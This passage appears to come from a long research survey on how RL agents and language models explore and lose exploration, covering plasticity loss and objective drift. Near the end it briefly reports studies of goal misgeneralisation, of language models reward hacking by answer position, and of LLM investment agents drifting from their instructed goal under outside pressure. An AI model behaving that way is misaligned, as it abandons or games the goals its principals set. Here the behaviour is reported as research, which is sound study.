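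In the third condition, training ignored rewards from later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to disappear, since an action that only brings information would then earn no credit. However, performance hardly changed in the bandit, and in the grid it fell from 0.670 to 0.408, which is still well above random play.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the bandit agent had come to use something like Thompson sampling. An agent that always takes the option with the highest average expected payoff has no incentive to explore. But a language model's estimates also vary with accidental details of the record it reads. If they vary widely when evidence is thin and settle down as it builds up, then picking the highest estimate is like drawing a possible world at random and acting as if it were the real one, as Thompson sampling does. The agent's choices did start out varied and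 become more predictable. Rentschler and Roberts call this "pseudo-Thompson sampling" and acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism theoretically.

The scores are only indirect evidence of how much each agent explored. When every task lasts one episode, nothing an agent learns can help it later, so exploring cannot raise its score. Thompson sampling, which explores by design, scored -0.066 in that condition. An agent with almost no memory will also score badly whether it explores or not, because it forgets what it finds. The results show that repetition and memory are necessary for exploration to raise scores.

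The record of where agents went in the grid is more direct. In one map, over ten trials, they gradually moved farther from the start and then concentrated on paths to the goal. But they spent 85% of their first three episodes on the starting square and one neighbouring square, and the worst failures came from repeatedly walking into walls. Some agents never found the goal, while others found it early by luck and stopped exploring.

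The training data also came from random actions, so the agent, unlike Duan's and Wang's, did not have to discover the benefits of exploration through its own behaviour. Each test began with a record of random play already in memory. If any of that play came from the current task, the agent had some information about the task before it acted, although its varied early choices suggest that it still had much to learn.

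### When the useful case becomes rare

A learned habit of exploring can disappear because exploring no longer improves the total score. Suppose a delivery robot trains in many towns and makes 20 deliveries in each. As before, the main road scores 0.6 per delivery, and a tunnel scores 0.9 in 30% of towns and 0.2 in the rest. Trying the tunnel first yields an average total of 13.52 per town, compared with 12 for staying on the main road, so the robot learns to try it.

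If training continues in a region where only 2% of tunnels are good, the first trip through a tunnel loses 0.386 on average, and what the robot learns from it is worth only 0.114 over the other 19 deliveries. Training should remove the habit of trying tunnels, which is efficient while the robot works in that region. If the engineers then fix its weights and send it back to the first region, it will never try a tunnel and will lose 1.52 per town on average. The robot has narrowed, even though its policy did not change on the way back.

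Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, studied a more troubling case, in which the agent gives up nothing to get the information and still gains reward by using it. At the start of each episode, a signal shows the agent which of two hidden conditions applies. During a delay, the agent must match random, irrelevant signals. It then sees a screen that is identical in both conditions and must give the answer that matches the original signal. It can do this reliably only if it has remembered that signal.

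Galozy measured how far the answer depended on the signal. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ on the final screen after one signal, and $\pi_1(a)$ its probability after the other, the behavioural distance is

$$d = \sum_a |\pi_0(a)-\pi_1(a)|.$$

An agent that ignores the signal has a distance of 0, and one that always gives different answers after the two signals has a distance of 2. An agent that gives the first answer 95% of the time after one signal and 5% of the time after the other has a distance of 1.8.

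Recurrent networks first trained with the two conditions equally likely, until the distance exceeded 1.9. Training then continued with one condition more common than the other. The final distances, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Share of the common condition | Behavioural distance |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.94 |
| 80% | 1.91 |
| 90% | 1.85 |
| 95% | 1.74 |
| 96.5% | 1.52 |
| 98% | 1.37 |

At 98%, reward stayed close to the best possible while that mix of conditions continued, but fell when Galozy reversed the mix. Galozy shows the fall as a curve, and its size can be estimated from the distances. With two possible answers, an agent that is nearly always right in the common condition will be right in the rare one with probability about $d/2$, or 68% here. During training it would still be right more than 99% of the time overall, because the rare condition seldom comes up. With the mix reversed,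 it would be right about 69% of the time.

An engineer watching average reward could easily miss this loss, because forgetting the signal lowers the agent's overall success in training by less than one percentage point. Even under the 98% mix, though, the agent would have earned more reward by remembering the signal. Unlike the tunnel robot, which gave up a test that wasn't worth running, this agent partly lost a useful response to information it received without any effort.

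Galozy's theorem gives a condition under which training must reduce the distance. Each training update combines a push from the common condition with a push from the rare one, in proportion to their shares. Suppose the push from the common condition has strength at least $k$ in the direction that reduces the distance fastest, where $k$ is positive, and the push from the rare condition has strength at most $L$ in any direction. If the share of the rare condition is $\delta$, the combined push towards a smaller distance is at least

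$$(1-\delta)k-\delta L,$$

which is positive whenever $\delta < k/(k+L)$. With $k=1$ and $L=9$, for example, a sufficiently small update will reduce the distance if the rare condition makes up less than 10% of cases.

The theorem assumes, without explaining why, that training in the common condition pushes towards a smaller distance. An agent could instead improve in the common condition and leave its response to the other signal unchanged. A likely reason for the push is that the network uses many of the same weights after both signals, so strengthening the common answer after one signal also strengthens it somewhat after the other. Galozy measured the pushes during training and found that the combined push towards a smaller distance stayed positive while the behaviour eroded.

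Larger networks did not prevent the loss. Networks with 32, 64 and 128 internal units had final distances of 1.35, 1.42 and 1.27, with large differences between runs. The distance levelled off well above zero, so the loss was incomplete.

The experiment has important limits. The networks were tiny and had to remember a single fact. They also received the signal without having to look for it, so the experiment tests only one part of exploration, whether an agent keeps using information. The reward for the final answer also fell from 5 to 1 when the second stage began, which could have weakened the incentive to remember. That change alone cannot explain the result, because agents in the 60% condition also received the lower reward and kept almost all of their distance, but it might have made the erosion worse at 98%.

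In a separate grid example, an agent could take a detour that revealed where the goal was. Galozy compared a policy that took the detour with a shortcut policy that always went to the same place. When the goal was there 90% of the time, the shortcut policy earned a high reward. When the odds were reversed, its reward dropped sharply, while the detour policy's reward remained stable. The example shows how much reward an agent can lose in a changed environment if it doesn't check where the goal is, but not that training would make an agent stop checking.

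Galozy also proves that averaging policies can erase a useful response to a signal. If one policy goes left after the first signal and right after the second, and another does the opposite, choosing between them by coin toss at each step produces a policy that ignores the signal. Engineers who combine several trained agents could therefore lose behaviour that depends on information, even without further training.

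### When the agent's own behaviour narrows its experience

An agent can make its experience one-sided even if the world stays the same. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) put a simulated agent in a branching maze with 127 locations and one fixed reward. The agent learned to predict the result of each move from its own travels. At each exploratory step, it had a probability $p$ of switching to pursue the reward until it found it. It then had to explore for seven steps.

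Agents with a higher $p$ learned less accurate models of the maze. The agents that reached the reward fastest had a $p$ of only about 0.025 to 0.05. Agents that never pursued reward had no reason to return to it, and strongly reward-driven agents followed incomplete maps and saw too little of the maze to correct them.

These agents did not learn how much to explore, because the researchers fixed $p$ and had the agents explore by explicitly calculating expected information. The experiment still shows how early exploitation can lead to further exploitation.

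### Periods of play without rewards

Sometimes training never teaches an agent to explore because early mistakes are penalized too heavily. In *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents* (2023), Gwern gives the example of Dactyl, a robot hand that OpenAI trained to turn a Rubik's cube. It might have learned a lot about the particular hand it was controlling by shaking and stretching its fingers for a few seconds. But it started each episode already holding the cube, and dropping the cube brought a penalty and ended the episode. Any agent that experimented boldly would have done badly before it could use what it learned.

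Gwern proposes setting all rewards to zero for a short period at the start of each episode. Training would still strengthen actions in that period if they led to higher rewards later, so the agent could learn which experiments were useful. It would get no bonus for novelty, so a television showing white noise would not attract it unless watching helped with the task.

In the tunnel example, if the first trip did not count towards the score, trying the tunnel would raise the robot's expected score even where only 2% of tunnels were good. The expected gain would be only 0.114 over the other 19 deliveries, so the robot might be slow to learn this in training. If every tunnel were bad, the robot would have no reason to test one, even with free play.

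Physical damage from free play persists even when the reward is set to zero. If Dactyl drops the cube, it has no cube to turn afterwards. Gwern suggests that engineers could let it learn to avoid such accidents, or reset the simulation before the real task begins. They could also label the free period or vary its length, so that the agent learns to recognise when experimenting is safe. A real warehouse robot would need to make this distinction, because swinging its arms every time it starts up would be undesirable.

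The proposal covers only exploration within one episode, so it would not lead an agent to sacrifice an episode to learn something useful for future training. Gwern wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried it.

### Do language models explore within a task?

A language model can use its context, the text it is currently processing, as a memory. If that text includes its earlier choices and their results, the model can in principle explore and adapt without any change to its weights.

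In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this by giving several language models bandit problems described in words. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it was told to reason step by step and given a summary of past results prepared by an outside program. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly useful as a starting point.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examines three reasons why models choose badly in such tasks. Greediness means settling too early on the best option found so far. Frequency bias means repeating whichever action appears most often in the context, even if it has earned little reward. A knowing–doing gap means having the necessary knowledge but failing to act on it. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning narrowed the knowing–doing gap and increased exploration in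 bandit problems and noughts and crosses.

Training by reward can reduce a model's variety in some tasks and strengthen its exploration in others, probably because the reward covers a single answer in some and a series of choices in others. When a model gives one answer to a mathematics problem, trying an unusual method brings no later benefit within that answer. In a bandit problem, trying a neglected option can improve many later choices, so training on the total reward can strengthen exploration even as it makes the policy more predictable in other ways.

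*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to longer tasks. Its method, LaMer, gives a model up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it can read during the next attempt. Training credits each attempt with later successes as well as its own, but a success one attempt later counts for 60% as much, and a success two attempts later for 36%.

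The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with models trained on separate attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts, with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary method, for comparison.

| Task | Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
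| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (online shopping) | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt but much better by the second, as one would expect if it gave up some immediate success for information. If a first-attempt success in MineSweeper scores 1 and later successes score less, as in training, LaMer averages about 0.60 per task and GiGPO about 0.54. GiGPO would be ahead if only the first attempt counted, so whether the extra exploration is worthwhile depends on whether the user will allow another try.

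Part of the gain probably came from better use of past mistakes. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so the model has no hidden facts to uncover, yet LaMer still improved a lot between attempts. What the model had in memory also made a large difference. It solved 34.8% of the Sokoban puzzles within three attempts when it had only the record of earlier attempts, and 56.4% when it had only written reflections.

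Jiang and colleagues also found that ordinary training made the model's sequences of actions much less varied, while LaMer preserved more of the variety. The untrained model was the most varied but did badly, so variety alone was not useful exploration. On two types of household task not used in training, LaMer solved 81.0% and 50.2%, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary training. Training with LaMer took about twice as long because the attempts had to run one after another.

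Other researchers try to change how a model explores without this kind of training. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) describes a method that lists past actions and rewards in the prompt and asks the model directly whether to explore or exploit. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports work that alters a model's internal activity to make it explore more or less.

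*Semantic Bandits* (2026) finds that the meaning of an option's label also biases a model's exploration. If the robot's two roads were called Express Way and Mud Lane, a language model might favour the first before driving either. That could be sensible if names are usually informative, but it could also leave a quicker road untried. The study measures how many options a model tries, how often it switches and how much reward it loses. These measures do not distinguish a search for information from random choice, repetition or the influence of a label, so a model that tried every road because all the names sounded fast would still look like a good explorer.

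## Whether lost exploration can be restored

A system that always does the same thing could have stopped exploring for several reasons, and the reason determines what would start it exploring again. Its exploration is idle if nothing it could find out would be worth the effort, as with the finished robot. Exploration is suppressed if alternatives would still be worth trying but the system has become very unlikely to try them, as with the hasty robot. It is gone if the network can no longer learn from what it tries, as with the stuck robot.

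### Telling idle, suppressed and gone apart

Researchers can test whether exploration is merely idle by changing the environment so that exploring is useful again. For example, a trained robot moved to an unfamiliar town should start trying side streets if it calculates the value of each trip or has learned to explore new towns. The test only works if the robot notices the change, and it wouldn't notice a new bridge on a street it never uses.

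Engineers can test whether exploration was suppressed by making the system choose more randomly. With language models, they do this by raising the temperature, $T$. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. After 20 training steps, the model with three strategies used A 98.9% of the time, B 1.1% of the time and C less than once in a billion attempts. If we treat each strategy as a single choice, a temperature of 2 raises B to 9.5%, and the chance that B appears in eight answers goes from 8% to 55%. C still appears only about once in 38,000 attempts, so the model would probably need to see examples of it. Exploration was suppressed if some of the revived answers turn out to be better than the usual ones, but it may have been idle if none are.

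Researchers can test whether a system has lost its ability to learn by training it on a new task and comparing it with a fresh network. The result is harder to interpret when the system has to gather its own data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) point out that reinforcement learning makes it hard to separate an algorithm's ability to learn from its ability to produce informative data. A system that never tries anything new will learn slowly even if its network has lost none of its ability to learn.

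This problem affects the best evidence that models with more entropy are better at learning a second task. Petrenko and colleagues found that their GRPO models did poorly at the second task. They started that stage from the best version of each model, so the result doesn't simply reflect deterioration late in the first stage. They attribute it to a lost ability to explore, but the models learned the second task from their own attempts, so a loss of plasticity could also explain it. Training both kinds of model on the same worked solutions would help separate the two explanations.

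A model can also behave very repetitively and still learn quickly. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model on a game with four possible sequences of answers. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, while its twin received the same rewards whatever it answered. The copies with control over their rewards gave the same sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays. Yet when both copies learned a new version of the game, they improved more than their twins in all eight pairs, by an average of four percentage points of the maximum reward. For the new version, the training program calculated each update from the probabilities of all four sequences, so the copies did not have to explore to learn.

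The game was tiny, and the experiment doesn't show that repetition itself helps. Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as the twins without control, so Schulz concludes that control mostly brought a benefit and that lacking it did little harm. The experiment does show why scoring a model's answers at one moment, as ordinary evaluations do, can miss differences in how fast models learn afterward.

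### How networks lose plasticity

A network that loses plasticity gets worse at learning new tasks, which is a different problem from forgetting old ones. To demonstrate this loss, Dohare and colleagues made a long series of equally difficult tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In each task, a network trained on 1,200 pictures of two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, and was then tested on telling them apart in 200 new pictures. The researchers reset only the network's output layer between tasks. Networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did worse than a much simpler linear network, or only slightly better.

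In another test, a network learned to recognise different kinds of object, with five kinds added at each stage until there were 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, because its earlier learning helped. After 40 kinds, that advantage began to turn into a handicap, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch.

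The same thing happened in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. Trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, it did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Keeping the friction constant didn't prevent the failure, though even then an agent's data changes as its behaviour does. The ant improved for about three million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode.

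Dohare and colleagues found three changes in networks that were losing plasticity. More of their units (artificial neurons) were dead, meaning they output zero for every example. Training cannot adjust the weights leading into a dead unit, because small changes to them have no effect on the output. In one long test, up to a quarter of the units died over 800 tasks. The weights also grew larger, which tends to slow learning. The units became more redundant too, which left the network with fewer distinct features for the next task to build on.

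These changes explain only part of the loss. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, made plasticity loss worse even though all three measures stayed about the same as in ordinary training. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks keep their plasticity longer when tasks change gradually. Gradual change may not be enough to protect them, though. Dohare and colleagues also saw errors rise in a task that changed one small piece of the input at a time, but the network in that test had only five hidden units.

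Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces the least useful units during training. For each unit, the algorithm keeps a running score,

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|,$$

where $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are the weights that carry it to the next layer. A unit scores low if it has little influence on the units after it. Every so often, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit therefore has no effect on the network's output until training finds a use for it. Because it starts with a score of zero, the algorithm protects it from replacement for a fixed number of updates.

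In the test with 100 kinds of object, the method replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates, which eliminated the loss of plasticity. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the ant improving throughout the constant-friction test. The penalty alone worked less well because it made the weights too small for the ant to settle on a good way of walking.

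These tests used continual backpropagation from the start of training, so they show that a network can keep its plasticity, which is easier than regaining it.

### Whether language models suffer from it

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting token embeddings) on eight languages in rotation, with five billion tokens per turn. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned and then discarded it. The main model was never trained on Vietnamese, so any change in learning speed had to come from its training on the other languages.

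More training helped at first, because knowing other languages made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually it began to hurt in models of every size. The two smallest models got worse immediately after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters got worse only after the seventh. The effect was small enough that differences between the training languages often hid it. The researchers fitted the start of the decline with

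$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of five-billion-token turns. On this curve, doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. A model with one billion parameters would start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with seven billion after about nine trillion.

Both predictions go well beyond the sizes tested, but they fit a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues. The researchers found that one-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than two trillion tokens of training, but found no consistent effect in seven-billion-parameter models trained on two trillion. That study used a fixed mixture of data. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mixed their eight languages, the three small models they tested still lost plasticity, so abrupt task changes cannot be the whole cause.

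Researchers did not find a single cause of the plasticity loss inside the networks. In a model with 53 million parameters, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, kept getting worse after its share of inactive units stopped rising.

Plasticity can also decline during the later training that prepares a model for use. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) examines models that imitated example answers for too long before starting reinforcement learning. They became overconfident, and their behaviour was hard to change with rewards. The proposed repair blends the model's weights with those of the original base model and then resets selected neurons. On mathematics and agent tasks, the repaired models gained more from reinforcement learning than the unrepaired ones. This is evidence that some lost plasticity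 can come back, but the method requires the base model.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Engineers can also use saved earlier versions of a model to restore suppressed exploration. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to answer difficult questions by searching the web and examining images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. Partway through training, the model's entropy dropped sharply, its scores stopped improving and it increasingly repeated a narrow set of research strategies.

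Small losses of variety add up over 75 rounds. If the model takes its most likely action 90% of the time in each round, it will take that action in every round only about once in 2,700 attempts. If the rate is 99%, it will do so in 47% of attempts.

The rescue method detects collapse by checking for two things at once:

$$\bar H_{u-w}-\bar H_u \ge \delta_H \quad\text{and}\quad |\bar a_u-\bar a_{u-w}| \le \delta_a.$$

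Here $\bar H_u$ and $\bar a_u$ are the average entropy and average answer score over the last $w$ updates, and $\delta_H$ and $\delta_a$ are thresholds. For example, with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.01, a fall in entropy from 0.40 to 0.25 nats would count as a warning if the score rose only from 0.350 to 0.355, but not if it rose to 0.45. The method responds only after several warnings in a row.

Tang and colleagues then restarted training from the version saved at step 20, before the collapse, with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate 25% lower than the original. Entropy eventually recovered, and by step 25 the model answered 42.3% of the validation questions correctly, more than in the original run.

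It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the rescue. Tang and colleagues plot the original run's score but don't state its value. The 42.3% comes from a test that allowed 75 rounds of tool use, whereas the formal evaluation on the same benchmark allowed 50 and gave 35.7%. They also changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, so either could have caused the improvement. The result also doesn't show that a collapsed policy can recover, because they discarded that policy and continued from an older one.

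From these results, Tang and colleagues argue that convergence and collapse are different, because a policy can seem to have converged when it has only become too narrow to find anything better. They therefore do not treat every fall in entropy as a failure, and they avoid a strong bonus early in training, when the model already explores a lot and needs to use its new successes.

However, their detection rule can't fully separate the two events. A model that had reached its best possible score would also show falling entropy and a flat score, so it would trigger the rule too. Restarting with more exploration provides better evidence. If the score rises above its old plateau, the model had more to learn. If it doesn't, the model may have finished learning, or the added randomness may not have led it to the better strategies.

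### Agents that never stop learning

In a world that keeps changing, restoring exploration once would not be enough. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* defines a continual problem as one in which all the best available agents never stop switching among a chosen set of fixed policies.

An experiment in the paper uses ten versions of a small grid world with different walls and rewards. At each step there is a 0.1% chance that the world will change to another version, and the agent isn't told when this happens. One agent always gives new results the same weight when it updates its estimates. Another gives them less and less weight, until it stops learning. Averaged over 250 runs, the agent that kept learning earned more. Both agents chose a random action 15% of the time throughout, so the second agent kept trying things even after it stopped learning from the results. Its failure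 to learn left it in much the same position as the stuck robot.

Under this definition, a problem is continual only if no policy in the chosen set is best to follow forever. Whether that is true can depend on which policies someone includes in the set. Suppose a bridge opens and closes at random, and a sign at the depot shows whether it is open. If the set contains only "always take the bridge" and "always take the High Street", the best robot must keep switching. If the set also contains "read the sign, then choose", that policy is best and the problem is no longer continual, even though the robot drives the same routes.

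The paper acknowledges this dependence but argues that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because limits on memory and computing power restrict which policies a designer can use. *Position* (2026) applies the definition to systems already in use and argues that they should keep learning wherever their performance can be measured. It criticises the usual practice of training a system and then fixing its weights, which treats a changing world as a series of separate problems.

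The case for never stopping also depends on the horizon. The grid experiment scores agents by their average reward over an unlimited future, in which there will always be another change to adapt to. But an agent can keep learning forever without exploring. In another of the paper's examples, an agent labels pictures and receives the correct label after every guess, so it can keep up with a changing world without ever giving up reward for information.

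## How a system's objective can drift, and what happens to curiosity

An agent that never stops learning may come to pursue something different from what it pursued at first. Objective drift is a change, during training or use, in what a system's behaviour is effectively directed at. It could end a system's curiosity or prolong it. People can easily see drift where none has happened, partly because they use the word "objective" for three different things.

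### Three things called the objective

The written reward is the formula the designers gave the training program, which for the delivery robot is minus the length of each trip in minutes. The behavioural goal is the goal that best describes what the robot does. The represented goal, if there is one, is something inside the network that stands for an outcome and steers the robot towards it.

Each can change while the others stay the same. If engineers freeze the robot's weights and then rewrite the reward formula, the robot drives as before. A language model that gets a new instruction may pursue a new goal, though its weights and training reward haven't changed. A network's represented goal could even switch from reaching the clinic to reaching red doors, and if the clinic has the only red door in town, every trip would look the same. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026)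 uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for goals that lead to the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere.

To test whether behaviour has a goal at all, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, followed a 2018 approach by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. It compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the system took:

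$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $R$ runs over possible goals, $d$ runs over fixed rules that serve no goal, and $\eta$ gives the starting probability of each. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if the first number is larger. In a small grid, a policy that went to where its target used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when its starting point moved had a 7% probability. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it doesn't show whether the network represents a goal.

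A network may not have one consistent goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game, CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values near the wall, and showing or hiding the coin made no clear difference. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases, moving past the area where it predicted the most reward.

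Most shifts from exploring to exploiting leave all three objectives unchanged. The robot still pursues short delivery times after an engineer switches off its random variation, or after it correctly calculates that too few deliveries remain to justify trying the tunnel. A language model whose entropy collapses still produces answers that the same checker rewards. A visit-count bonus shrinks even though its formula stays the same, but an observer who didn't know about the bonus might think the robot had lost interest in new streets. A timetable that lowers $\beta$ is an exception, because it changes the written reward.

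If a delivery robot keeps taking the High Street, closing the street would help to show what the robot's goal is. A robot that aims to make deliveries should look for another route, while one whose goal has become using the High Street would wait at the barrier.

### Keys that no longer open anything

A goal is instrumental if a system pursues it as a means to something else, and terminal if the system pursues it for its own sake. A system's objective can change when an instrumental goal that always led to reward becomes terminal.

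The keys-and-chests experiment, which Langosco and colleagues built from a 2019 suggestion by Matthew Barnett, is an early example. An agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, at the corner of the screen.

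The detours for useless keys reduce the discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a chest ten steps away is worth 0.90 of its full reward. Adding a 20-step detour lowers this to 0.74.

Little in training taught the agent to value keys only as a means of opening chests. Collecting every key and opening chests along the way earned a high reward, and keys gave more frequent signs of progress than chests did. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a later version with 3 keys and 10 chests in one kind of maze and 10 keys and 3 chests in the other. It defines the suspected goal as a reward for keys as well as chests. In most mazes with few keys, this goal and the true one lead to similar routes, so training there does little to distinguish them.

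The experiment shows that a system can keep pursuing a means after it no longer serves its purpose. It doesn't show that the agent wanted keys in any sense beyond this behaviour, since a habit of heading for every visible key would produce the same result. The agent also didn't change during the test, because it was no longer training. The new mazes revealed a difference between pursuing keys and opening chests that training had not settled.

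Applied to exploration, this result suggests that curiosity could outlast its usefulness. If finding new streets always shortened the robot's deliveries in training, it might keep looking for them in a town with only one road to the clinic. Speed is also a means, so a language model that learned to give short answers on easy problems might keep giving them on hard ones, even when using more tokens carries no penalty. A system that treats a means as an end can stay either curious or efficient, depending on which one training kept rewarding.

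Designers can make a similar mistake in the written reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses a world with three states, which can be adapted to the delivery robot. Suppose the robot waits 100 steps on average for an order, spends one step studying the map for a reward of −1, and then spends one step making a delivery for a reward of 20. Its average reward is 19/102, or about 0.19 per step. The designers then notice that studying leads to deliveries, so they change the reward for studying from −1 to 1. Repeating the full cycle now earns 21/102, or about 0.21 per step, but studying the map forever earns 1 per step. The robot therefore never makes another delivery, and under the original reward it gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

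Marklund and colleagues proved that in their three-state world even a slight confusion of means and ends has this effect if the final reward is large enough and the wait for it long enough. The confusion can easily arise when a program learns a reward from people's choices, because people often choose things for what they lead to. The proof covers only that world, but they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can repeat the means at will but reach the end only rarely. Gathering information often fits that description. Ng and colleagues' condition for safe reward shaping would rule out such a bonus.

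### When a drive stops earning reward

Training could also remove a drive that no longer earns reward. For example, an agent's habit of exploring might weaken after its curiosity bonus has faded. How much the drive weakens may depend on whether it interferes with the new task. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. They trained 12 agents on one goal and 96 on two goals in succession, with three million steps for each goal. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

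An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds, although neither earned any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew, and its preference for the new goal's other feature grew less than it would have otherwise.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until the goal's total value reaches a ceiling. If all features are equally easy to learn and do not affect one another, the result is

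$$w = w_0 + \frac{c-\phi\cdot w_0}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi,$$

where $w_0$ and $w$ list the values before and after a stage, $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the current goal and a 0 for every other, and $c$ is the ceiling. With a ceiling of 2, training on blue diamonds gives blue and diamond a value of 1 each. Training on red crosses then gives red and cross a value of 1 each and leaves the old values as they were. If the second goal is a red diamond instead, diamond already supplies half the total. Diamond rises to 1.5 and red reaches only 0.5. The full model lets features differ in strength and influence one another. On the data used to fit it, it picked the preferred object in 88% of clear-cut comparisons.

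In these two-stage runs, the old preference did not reduce the agent's reward during the second stage, because the mazes contained no blue diamonds to chase. Brown and Young's equations also cover training with a second object in the maze that earns no reward. In the equations, this training lowers the value of that object's features, but the effect weakens as the agent goes to the object less often. If a taste for novelty works the same way, it should survive training that offers nothing novel, and it should shrink where novelty competes with deliveries, though perhaps never to zero. Nobody has shown that it does, and preferences for coloured shapes in toy mazes are very different from curiosity.

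*Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an older experiment in which a learned goal outlasted its reward and then disappeared. Agents in a grid world learned to chop trees as fast as possible while they were still clumsy, when faster chopping always brought more reward. Once they became competent, they cut down every tree and went for long periods without reward. Eventually they discovered sustainable strategies. To recover, the agents had to keep learning and try something other than constant chopping, so an agent that had lost the ability to do either might never have recovered.

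### Goals that fit only the training environment

The CoinRun agent is a standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the goal a developer or user gives the system is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but training gave the agent no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

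It is hard to predict which wrong goal a system will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on yellow lines, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, but Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than colour. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) deliberately produced a similar failure in language models by training them on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models learned to choose answers by position.

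A system could seem to lose its curiosity for the same reason. If every training town had a fast tunnel, a policy of trying tunnels would earn as much reward as a policy of finding out which road is fastest. In a town with an untested bridge and no tunnel, a robot that had learned to try tunnels would stay on the main road. It would never have learned to investigate roads in general, though someone watching might conclude that its curiosity had faded when it arrived.

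### Goal drift in language models

Language-model agents receive many of their goals in words, so researchers can check whether the agents stick to those goals. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal of either making profits or reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News articles and emails then pressed for the other goal without ordering the agent to change. The drift score was the share of the budget the agent invested in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share in the test run, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2.

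Average scores over 20 runs with a plainly stated goal ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for lower emissions. Telling the agents to ignore everything except their goal reduced drift significantly.

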